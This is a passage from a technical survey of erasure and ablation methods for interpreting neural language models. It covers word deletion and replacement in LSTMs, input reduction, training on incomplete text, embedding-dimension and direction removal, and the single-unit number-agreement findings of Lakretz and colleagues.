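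The bidirectional LSTM's most harmful word, at −0.90, was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative review. Other harmful words included "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li and colleagues found that such words often describe the story rather than the film, or occur in a context that reverses their usual meaning. Harmful words also appear in ironic and hypothetical statements, and in concessions like the one about Michelle Williams. "Skip" was harmful for all three networks, so neither gates nor reading in both directions solved the problem with that word.

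These lists are useful for finding errors, but a few entries are harder to interpret. One review consists of the single word "brimful" and a full stop, with a neutral label. Erasing "brimful" improved the prediction of both the LSTM (−0.69) and the plain network (−0.86). With only a full stop left as input, the networks presumably favoured the neutral label, which happened to be correct. This score depends as much on how a network handles a nearly empty text as on how it processes the word.

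### The fewest words that flip a decision

Scoring words one at a time misses words that matter only in combination. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. A review of 120 words has about 10³⁶ subsets, too many to check, so they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose which words to erase. If the classifier's label changes, the reward is one divided by the number of erased words, so erasing two words gives a reward of 0.5 and erasing ten gives 0.1. If the label stays the same, the reward is zero. A penalty for switching between keeping and erasing words encourages the network to remove whole phrases.

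They tried this on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, in which guests rate service, location, rooms and value separately from 1 to 5. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so for each aspect they selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the others. They trained two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to weight words and sentences. In the published examples, flipping the memory network's decision mostly meant erasing phrases about the relevant aspect. The LSTM required more erasures, sometimes of passages about other aspects.

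Li and colleagues take the memory network's tidier explanations as a sign that it is the better model. It was more accurate, but the explanations add little evidence, because the LSTM's messy ones may have accurately reflected a classifier that had learned little about either aspect. The LSTM got only 30% of room ratings and 31% of value ratings right, while a simple linear classifier based on word pairs got 41% and 46%. The search is also approximate, so a smaller flipping set may exist. Any change of label counts, even from 4 to 5, so a small set may only mean that the review was close to the boundary between two ratings.

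### How far back an LSTM language model reads

Researchers can erase context at different distances from the word a language model is predicting. Khandelwal, He and colleagues did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), using LSTMs with three layers of 1,150 units each. They trained the models on the Penn Treebank (0.9 million tokens of newspaper articles) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia articles). They then altered the text before each predicted word and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 60 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

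The paper's first experiment kept only the most recent tokens. Perplexity came within 1% of its normal value with about 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2, which the paper summarises as about 200. Changing the model's size or dropout rate changed its perplexity but not this range. The range depended on the word being predicted. Predicting a determiner such as "the" needed only the last 10 tokens, and frequent words in general needed no more than 50, while rare words benefited from more than 200.

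Khandelwal and colleagues then shuffled the context instead of dropping it. Shuffling a stretch of 20 tokens had little effect unless they were the most recent 20, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. To test whether the model was ignoring distant text, they replaced that text with random passages from the training data, which raised the loss. The model evidently kept some information about which words had occurred far back, but not about their order.

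They also compared content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with function words (all others). Dropping all content words more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, while dropping the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Dropping the function words instead raised it by about 15%, roughly as much as dropping an equal number at random. More than 20 tokens back, only content words had a sizeable effect. In the language models that Kádár and colleagues studied, omission scores were much more even across word classes. The texts and models were different, but a function word could also change the model's state without much affecting later predictions.

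The last experiments tested the prediction of words that had already occurred in the text. When the earlier occurrence was within 50 tokens, erasing it raised perplexity by almost 9%, while erasing everything further back raised it by only 3.5%. When the word had occurred only further back, erasing it raised perplexity by 2%, while erasing all the distant text raised it by 12%. The model seems to copy a word directly if it occurred nearby, but to rely on the general topic if it occurred only further back.

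Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) show in *Beyond State Capacity* that a model with a fixed-size state can fail to recall exact details from far back for reasons other than a lack of room in the state. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name to look up, then a phone book, and then asked for the number. Because the name came first, the models had to remember only one entry, but accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Adding one word to mark the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

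Yarden and colleagues then ran the model on the unmarked phone book, but used the gate values (step sizes) from the marked version for the number's ten digits. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked version. The state had room for the number, but without the mark the gates didn't write it strongly enough. When erasing a distant word has little effect, the model may not have treated the word as important when reading it.

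### Text unlike anything in training

Khandelwal and colleagues deliberately tested their models on altered text without training them on it. They acknowledge this mismatch and treat the measured losses as upper bounds. Training included word dropout at a rate of 0.1, which exposed the models to some missing words but not to passages without any nouns or verbs.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that perplexity was 25% higher with only 13 tokens of context than with the full text. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio had reported a rise of about 8% for an LSTM that they trained on contexts of that length. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the difference to training, including a different way of propagating errors. If they are right, up to two thirds of the 25% could come from the network's unfamiliarity with short contexts. But a network trained on short contexts may learn to get more out of them,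 so the 8% may underestimate the effect of losing the earlier words.

They also tested whether deleting an earlier occurrence of a word raises perplexity only because it breaks the grammar. Replacing the word with another of the same part of speech and similar frequency raised perplexity by up to 14%, more than deleting it did. Broken grammar is therefore unlikely to be the main reason deletion raises perplexity, though the substitute may have raised it in a different way, by making a different continuation more likely.

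The problem could be more serious in classification. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that treats any ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but "It's a" as negative. Deleting a word needed for the grammar would change the output for a positive review, giving that word a high score even if it expressed no opinion, but would change nothing for a negative review. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives a milder example, in which replacing the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding symbol lowers the probability of the predicted label from 0.979 to 0.890.

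The usual objection is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this unconvincing. They argue that, for a given trained network, removing the words clearly caused the change, and that a network trained on such text would be a different network.

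Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what a network learned from its data, but when a text is unlike anything in training, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose a researcher trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment and then scores each word by replacing it with a mask symbol. That training never included the symbol, so the network's response to it cannot come from the sentiment data, but every score depends on that response. Such a score can correctly describe what the network does and still mislead people about what it has learned.

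### Input reduction

These examples suggest that strange text makes a network less confident, so erased words look more important than they are. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that the opposite can happen. Their method, input reduction, removes the least important word from a text, recalculates the scores, and repeats this while the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance from gradients to save time, and found that this selected the same words as trying every deletion. They also searched among the five least important words at each step to find shorter texts.

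"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" tests three systems that read text with LSTMs. One answers questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), one answers questions about an image (VQA), and one decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). The paper shortens only the question for SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence for SNLI. On average, 2.27 words remained for SQuAD, 2.30 for VQA and 1.50 for SNLI, with the system's answer unchanged. People then did the same tasks with the full and the reduced texts.

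| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (partial credit for overlapping answers) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

Reducing the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did" raised the system's confidence in its correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91. When people had to choose between a reduced text and an equally short random selection of words from the original, they picked each about equally often for most tasks.

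A surprising importance score can reflect a fault in the system being tested. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos". The accompanying paragraph also described where the other team practised, so the question no longer had a clear answer, but the system's confidence stayed around 0.9. As Feng and colleagues point out, the low score for "Broncos" was faithful because the system relied little on the word. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one unimportant word was removed. A word's score may therefore hold only for the exact sentence in which it was measured.

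Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a network to be unsure about nonsense. But some of the remaining words may be real clues, even if the text looks like nonsense to people. When the researchers fed SNLI sentences reduced using one network to a second network with a different design, the second made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, where chance would be about a third. Accidents of one network's training can hardly explain this agreement. Feng and colleagues note that SNLI's second sentences contain patterns that allow a network to do well without seeing the first.

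As a remedy, they fine-tuned the networks to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when given a reduced text. Accuracy on normal text barely changed. The average length of the reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. One question that had been reduced to "did" before fine-tuning was reduced to "spend Astor money on?" afterward. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts of the same length didn't help.

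Similar experiments on large Transformer models aim to shorten prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts that contained worked examples without changing the content of the output. Models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated the largest cuts, up to 87%. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) found that removing the 20% of prompt tokens with the lowest importance scores did not reduce most models' performance on four tasks. Both studies conclude that prompts contain a lot of redundant text. This is probably true, but a stable output doesn't prove it, because input reduction shows that a model can keep its answer after losing something essential.

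### Replacing the word instead of deleting it

The simplest repair is to put a fixed placeholder where the word was. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many current implementations do this because deletion can make the text unfamiliar. In a recurrent network, a placeholder also keeps the earlier words at their original distance from the end. But the placeholder may be unfamiliar too, so Harbecke and Alt put real words in the gap. Their score is

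f(x) − Σ p(v) · f(x with v in the gap)

where f is the probability of a label, v is a possible replacement, and p(v) is the probability that a language model, in this case BERT, gives to v in that position. They estimate the sum from 100 sampled replacements per word.

Kim and colleagues use the same average but calculate it almost exactly, which they call marginalising over replacements. They include every word with a probability above 0.00001. This cutoff leaves an average of 791 candidates per position out of 30,522 and hardly changes the scores. They compare predictions by their log odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which also reduces the inflation in the formula from 2016. A fall from 0.99 to 0.5 is about 5 times as large as a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 on this scale, compared with 72 times under the 2016 formula.

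Replacing a word instead of deleting it repairs the grammar, but the score then compares the sentence with what the writer might have written instead, rather than with a sentence that lacks the word. In an example from Harbecke and Alt, a review reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Only their replacement methods gave "forced" a high score, because words like "warm" and "beautiful" fit the gap and make the classifier switch to positive. If "forced" is deleted, the review is still negative. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the word "bit" counts against a negative label in a review that calls a film disappointing, because a likely alternative such as "very" would have been harsher.

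The two kinds of score can differ a lot. For a RoBERTa classifier, Harbecke and Alt found an average correlation between them of 0.60 on an inference task, 0.52 on film reviews, and only 0.25 on telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The low correlation on the last task is unsurprising, since deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical and so changes the correct answer. The correlations don't show which score is better, and Harbecke and Alt say there is no general way to evaluate explanations.

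Kim and colleagues tested their method on film-review classifiers, including a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT. They replaced up to 20% of a review's words, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how quickly the probability of the predicted label fell. The average area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for replacing words with an unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for zeroing them. The advantage is small, and the test may favour their method because both replace words with samples from BERT. Their method also gave lower average scores than zeroing to words that people had tagged as neutral (0.053 against 0.175), but this is evidence of plausibility to people more than of faithfulness to the model.

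The new assumption is that the replacement model is good. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier was the same. The scores therefore depend on both the classifier and the replacement model. If the surrounding words make the erased word easy to guess, the replacement model will mostly put it back, and the score will be close to zero however much the classifier depends on the word. For example, the replacement model will produce plural nouns after "these", so replacing "boys" in "these boys" hardly tests whether the network needs the plural.

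BERT also causes a problem for next-word prediction because it uses the text on both sides of the gap. If that text includes the verb "greet", BERT will suggest plural subjects, and the subject will wrongly appear not to matter. The replacement model should use only the words before the prediction under study. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tests importance scores for language models with generated alternative texts. Its results were consistent across different text generators, which is encouraging for the choice of replacement model, but not across simpler kinds of token replacement.

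### Training on incomplete text

Hase and colleagues found less support for replacement. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from texts in five ways, and used the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers to measure how familiar the resulting texts were. Using mask symbols and hiding words from the attention mechanism lowered accuracy the least. Compared with the best method, accuracy was up to about 5 points lower with deleting words, up to about 10 points lower with zeroing their embeddings, and often more than 10 points lower with averaging over replacements.

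This doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, who scored one word at a time and stopped their test at 20% because BERT's suggestions get worse as more words are removed. Accuracy is also a questionable measure of familiarity for this method, because a good classifier should change its answer when "awful" replaces "great". The ranking is of limited use for recurrent models, since a word can't be hidden from the attention mechanism in an LSTM that doesn't have one.

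Hase and colleagues prefer to train the network on incomplete text. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets but raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words and reduced the measured effects of removal. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered confidence by 55.8 points in an ordinary network, but by only 31.6 points in one trained on incomplete text. Much of the words' apparent importance in the ordinary network therefore depended on its never having trained on such text.

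This remedy requires retraining, so the scores describe the new network rather than the original one. Researchers must also decide what the network should output for an incomplete text. Hase and colleagues train it to give the original label, so it learns how likely each label is given the remaining words. Feng and colleagues train it to be as uncertain as possible. Erasing the same word could therefore lower confidence by very different amounts in the two networks.

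For language models, the natural output to measure is the prediction of the next word. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) found that GPT-2, a Transformer, predicts poorly from incomplete contexts, and proposes training with word dropout that removes different amounts of text. Its method then reverses input reduction, starting with very little context and adding the most useful word at each step until the model's top prediction is the same as with the full text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) argues that scores based on hiding words are valid only for models fine-tuned on masked text.

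Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to avoid retraining. They found that incomplete inputs often push a classifier towards one particular answer. For example, covering irrelevant parts of a brain scan made an image classifier miss a tumour that was still visible. They leave the network as it is and change its output scores from z to Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the adjusted prediction for an incomplete input matches the network's prediction for the complete input. On medical tasks with images, tables and text, this often removed the bias as well as retraining did, or better. The text tasks were exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, with random words replaced by a placeholder.

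The method assumes that one correction works for all inputs with roughly the same share of missing words. The correction can undo a general tendency towards one answer, but not a strange response to the loss of a particular word. It is also hard to apply to next-word prediction, because W has one entry for every pair of possible outputs. A question with four answers needs 16 entries, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words needs 2.5 billion. Sridhar and colleagues warn that such a large correction could overfit, and suggest a simpler one that rescales each output separately.

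## Removing embedding dimensions and comparing layers

Li and colleagues also set one embedding dimension at a time to zero for every word, leaving the trained network otherwise unchanged. They scored each dimension by the same relative change in loss that they used for whole words. The networks in this experiment were feed-forward classifiers, which process a fixed number of word vectors in one pass and carry no state from word to word. The results therefore concern the embeddings that a recurrent model would receive and are not evidence about recurrence.

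### The GloVe frequency dimensions

The 50-dimensional embeddings came from word2vec and GloVe, which learn a word's vector from the words that occur near it. Three of the eight tasks were to label words in a sentence by part of speech, type of named entity, or position in a phrase (chunking). For these, the network received the vectors of the word and its neighbours. The other five tasks were to predict a word's prefix, suffix, sentiment, shape (in effect, its length) or frequency from its vector alone. Every network had two intermediate layers of 50 tanh units.

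With word2vec, the important dimensions varied by task. Part-of-speech tagging and chunking shared dimension 34, for example, while named entities, prefixes and suffixes shared dimensions 4 and 31. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task, though its numbering is unrelated to word2vec's.

Li and colleagues then removed dimension 31 from the GloVe vectors and trained new networks, in which dimension 26 dominated. Importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both and trained again. Both dimensions are correlated with how common a word is, with an R² of 0.55 for dimension 31 and 0.27 for dimension 26, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The table gives test accuracy with GloVe vectors, except in the last row, where lower is better.

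| Task | All dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 | All, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.857 |
| Named entities | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Chunking | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.907 |
| Prefix | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.339 | 0.317 |
| Suffix | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.239 |
| Sentiment | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| Shape | 0.256 | 0.259 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
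| Frequency (squared error) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 | 0.861 |

Removing the dominant dimension and retraining barely changed accuracy. Removing dimension 31 lowered sentiment accuracy, but the test set had only 446 words, so the drop amounts to about 17 words. The drop disappeared when dimension 26 was also removed.

### What a network relies on and what a task requires

Zeroing a dimension in a trained network tests how much that network relies on it, but testing whether the task requires the dimension means training a new network without it. The original part-of-speech tagger relied heavily on dimension 31, yet a tagger trained without it did just as well.

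Retraining shows that a task can do without the dimension, but the task may still depend on word frequency. Even without dimensions 31 and 26, the GloVe vectors predicted frequency with an error of 0.413, compared with 1.059 for the full word2vec vectors. The other 48 GloVe dimensions evidently contain plenty of information about frequency, which the retrained taggers may have used.

Li and colleagues suggest that the original networks relied on dimension 31 because word frequency is useful. That is plausible, but zeroing the dimension may have exaggerated the reliance, especially if its value is far from zero for most words. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that word vectors share a large common component. In a set of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, the mean vector had a length of 3.15, while individual word vectors had an average length of 8.30. Setting dimension 31 to its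 average value instead of zero would have been a fairer test.

### Dropout and higher layers

When Li and colleagues trained the networks with dropout, importance spread more evenly over the dimensions. GloVe dimensions 31 and 26 lost most of their influence, except in predicting frequency. Li and colleagues explain that a network has to learn to use other dimensions if the dominant one is sometimes missing. But dropout also gets the network used to zeros, which could lower the importance scores even if the network used the dimensions as much as before. Dropout lowered performance on every task except suffixes.

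Importance was also more even in the higher layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks spread information from a few input dimensions over many units, so the final decision doesn't depend on any one unit. Part of the difference may come from scale, because zeroing a tanh unit changes it by at most 1, while an embedding dimension has no such limit. The pattern may not carry over to an LSTM, where zeroing a unit also changes the gates at later words.

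### One feature on one axis or two

All of these scores assume that a single coordinate is a meaningful part of an embedding, which may not be true. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the first of which records frequency, and the network extracts frequency by multiplying the embedding by the weights (1, 0). For a word with the embedding (4, 2), the result is 4. Now rotate every embedding and the weights by 45 degrees. The embedding becomes (1.41, 4.24) and the weights become (0.71, 0.71). The result is still 4, but both coordinates now contribute to it.

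| Output after | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 |
| Zeroing the first coordinate | 0 | 3 |
| Zeroing the second coordinate | 4 | 1 |
| Removing the frequency direction | 0 | 0 |

The two networks compute the same function, but zeroing single coordinates gives them different importance scores. The operation in the last row removes a direction instead of a coordinate. It replaces the embedding x with x − (u · x)u, where u is a unit vector along that direction, and the result doesn't depend on the axes.

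Li and colleagues' classifiers allow the same rotation, because their first layer multiplies the embeddings by a weight matrix. After a random rotation in 50 dimensions, a feature that had been on one axis would typically have about 14% (1/√50) of its size along each new axis. The networks would make exactly the same predictions, but dimension 31 would probably no longer dominate. The finding that the networks rely on something related to frequency would still hold, but the dominance of a single dimension depends on the choice of axes.

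The methods that produce the embeddings don't fix the axes either. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that word2vec and GloVe fit the text only through products of word vectors and context vectors, so applying any invertible transformation to the word vectors and its inverse to the context vectors leaves the fit unchanged. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) makes a similar argument for embeddings that feed a prediction layer, and advises against interpreting their coordinate values.

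Training can still favour particular axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the vector that carries information between a Transformer's layers. When they rotated it in a trained model and adjusted the weights to match, the loss barely changed. Yet before the rotation, extreme values were concentrated in a few coordinates. They mainly suspect that the cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the updates to each weight separately, but they do not call this proven. A similar effect may explain why one GloVe axis holds so much frequency information.

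A few coordinates can also have a large effect in recent language models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for coordinates in the last layer of eight Transformers that had extreme values on most inputs. Pythia-12B had 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. Zeroing them lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. When the researchers kept only the 36 extreme coordinates and zeroed the rest, the model predicted "the" for about 15,000 of 50,000 texts.

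In five of the eight models, these coordinates constantly favoured common words, and the other coordinates had to outweigh them when a rarer word was right. The other three models differed, and in two of them zeroing the extreme coordinates lowered the score by at most 0.4 points. Early in training, Pythia already over-predicted common words without the coordinates that later had this effect. As with GloVe, a trained model can rely on a few coordinates for something it could do in another way.

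### Removing directions instead of coordinates

Word2vec vectors reflect word frequency, even though Li and colleagues found no single word2vec dimension strongly associated with it. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that the vectors of common words are, on average, more similar to one another than those of other words, in both word2vec and GloVe.

Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean from word vectors and removed up to four of the directions along which the vectors vary most, then trained recurrent text classifiers on the result. They found that the top two directions largely encode word frequency. Accuracy rose in 26 of 30 comparisons across plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. For example, an LSTM that sorted questions by type improved from 85.8% to 91.2% with GloVe vectors. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they chose the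 number of directions that worked best. Still, it suggests that recurrent classifiers don't need these directions if they train without them, much as the feed-forward networks didn't need dimension 31.

Removing one direction may not be enough to remove a feature. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore trains a series of probes on Pythia and on Mamba. A probe is a small linear classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. After training each probe, the paper removes the direction that the probe uses and trains a new probe on what remains, until no probe does better than chance. It then removes all of these directions from the running model without retraining it.

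In nine of ten cases, removing several directions caused a relative performance loss of 0.78 to 0.98, while removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.039. Removing a single direction had instead suggested that the models hardly needed the information. In another case, removing 23 directions left a new probe close to chance at reading parity (whether a count is odd or even), but did not reduce the model's performance. The random control matters more when more directions are removed. On a task with nested brackets, removing 256 random directions, a third of the layer, caused a loss of 0.418 in Pythia.

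Retraining also affects what probes show after an ablation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions that best represented which language a model was processing. A probe trained before the removal then did little better than chance at identifying the language, but a new probe trained on the altered activations was almost perfect. The old probe relied on the removed directions, but the information was also available elsewhere in the activations. A drop in an old probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the information is gone.

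### Gates and the choice of axes

In an LSTM or a GRU, a researcher can rotate the embeddings without changing the function, because the weight matrices that first multiply them can absorb the rotation. The same isn't true of the hidden state, because the gates act on each unit separately. Suppose an LSTM's memory cell holds (4, 2) and the forget gates are 0.9 and 0.5. One step of forgetting leaves (3.6, 1). If one rotates the memory by 45 degrees, applies the same gates and rotates it back, the result is (2.4, 0.6). The two results match for every memory only if the gates are equal. Tanh causes a similar problem because it also acts on each unit separately.

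Reordering an LSTM's units doesn't change its accuracy if the weights and biases are reordered to match. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists the ones that have to move together. A unit's number is arbitrary, but the separation between units is built into the update, so single units are a more natural target for ablation than single embedding dimensions. A unit may not have a simple meaning, though, since a network can spread one feature over several units.

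State-space models vary in this respect. In Mamba-1, each coordinate of the state decays at its own rate, so a rotation generally changes the result. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *LightMamba* when they tried to compress Mamba-2 by using rotations to remove extreme values. They rotated the activations around the linear layers but not the state update, because multiplying coordinates one by one doesn't commute with rotation. *RWKVQuant* (2025) reports similar obstacles in RWKV, another family of recurrent models.

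The argument in *LightMamba* does not hold for the decay inside a single Mamba-2 head. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains that all coordinates in a head share one decay rate, so forgetting shrinks the state without changing its direction. Decay therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes within a head, although it does distinguish heads from one another. Mamba-3 also rotates coordinates in fixed pairs, by an angle that depends on the input. Information written to one coordinate can move to its partner at the next word, so it makes more sense to ablate the pair than either coordinate alone.

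## Ablating single units in grammatical agreement

Because an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, one unit can keep a piece of information while the rest of the hidden state changes. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that keep grammatical number this way. They ablated all 1,300 units of an English language model, one at a time, and checked whether the model still chose the right verb form.

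### The network and the test sentences

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) had trained the network to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) had concluded in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* that this kind of training was not enough, because nouns between the subject and the verb pushed accuracy below chance. Gulordava and colleagues searched more widely for good training settings and got better results. They also tested nonsense sentences such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the network can't rely on which subjects usually go with which verbs. In English, its accuracy was 81.0% on natural sentences and 74.1% on nonsense ones.

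Because natural sentences differ in many ways at once, Lakretz and colleagues built sets of sentences with a fixed structure, filling the slots from short lists of words. They varied whether each noun was singular or plural and generated 600 sentences for every combination. The network processed each sentence up to the verb. Its prediction counted as correct if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

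### Two units with exceptional effects

Lakretz and colleagues ablated a unit by fixing its activation at zero. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of the sentence types. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Text before the verb | Full network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82 |
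| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |

Lakretz and colleagues call unit 776 the plural unit because ablating it lowers agreement accuracy only for plural subjects, and unit 988 the singular unit because ablating it does so only for singular subjects. Accuracy falls most when a noun of the other number stands between the subject and the verb. These were the only two units whose ablation consistently brought accuracy in these hard conditions to around chance, though this includes an accuracy of 63.7%, above the 50% expected by chance.

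Neither ablation noticeably affects short sentences, including those with one or two adverbs before the verb. Distance seems to matter even without a second noun, since "openly and deliberately" is enough to make both units important.

Ablating each of the network's other units serves as the size-matched random control, and almost none of these ablations did comparable damage. Lakretz and colleagues also report that the key findings held in networks trained with other random starting weights and different settings.

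### Why natural text revealed only one unit

Lakretz and colleagues repeated the ablations on the natural sentences from the 2016 study. Ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating the singular unit lowered it by less than 10 points. A researcher using only this test would have missed the singular unit.

Averaging over different kinds of sentences can hide an effect of this size. In the sentences with "near the car" or "near the cars", the plural unit matters for both kinds of plural subject, with drops of 44.0 and 20.7 points. The singular unit matters for only one kind of singular subject, with a drop of 33.0 points. If a test contained all four kinds of sentences equally often, and all the other drops were zero, the average drop would be 16.2 points for the plural unit and 8.3 for the singular one.

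The network may also need the singular unit less often. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split the same network's predictions into contributions from different sources, and found that it predicts singular verbs by default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural one. With this default, losing the singular unit should matter mainly when something else favours the plural, as "cars" does in "the boy near the cars". The default is surprising because plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text, and Lakretz and colleagues had suggested that a network would default to the more common plural when uncertain.

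### What the two units store

Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates and memory cells of both units as the network read sentences like "the boy near the cars", because accuracy after an ablation doesn't show what a unit normally does. They had worked out beforehand how the gates must behave to store the subject's number, keep later words from overwriting it and output it just before the verb.

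Both units followed this pattern closely. The singular unit wrote to its cell when the subject was singular, and the plural unit did so when it was plural. A second noun of the other number left the stored value largely intact. The only exception was that the input gate did not close completely at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

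These recordings also help justify using zero as the ablation value. Each unit stores a negative value when the subject has the number it tracks, and writes much less when the subject has the other number. Setting the plural unit to zero therefore probably puts it close to its state after a singular subject. This pattern also explains why ablating each unit affects only sentences whose subject has the number that unit tracks.

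These units influence the verb through their weights to the output layer. For each unit, the weights to singular and plural verb forms fall into separate groups. The signs of these weights match the negative stored values, so a stored singular raises the scores of singular forms such as "greets". The weights of two arbitrary comparison units show no such separation.

### Ten more units for short distances

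Since ablating any single unit left agreement in short sentences intact, the network must have had another source of number information. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the network's cells at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988. They then applied it at each later word, using only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) had used similar classifiers on LSTM states, and had also altered those states to improve the choice of verb.

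The measure of success was the chance that the classifier would score a random plural case above a random singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is consistently wrong. This chance stayed fairly high up to the second "the" in "the boys near the car", then fell to about 0 at "car". The rest of the network still encoded number, but it had switched to that of the latest noun. Classifiers that used only the plural unit or only the singular unit stayed accurate throughout.

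Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units in the second layer that switch in this way and whose output weights also separate singular from plural verbs. They ablated these ten together, then all twelve number units, and compared the damage with that from 1,000 ablations of the same number of random units. In every easy sentence set, both ablations reduced performance significantly more than the random ones (p < 0.01), but the p-value does not measure how large the reduction was.

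None of these ten units had stood out when ablated alone. The same can happen in larger models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model use "an" before a vowel. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six substantially changed the model's predictions. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Testing units one at a time can therefore identify a unit that has no substitute, but will miss a group whose members can compensate for one another.

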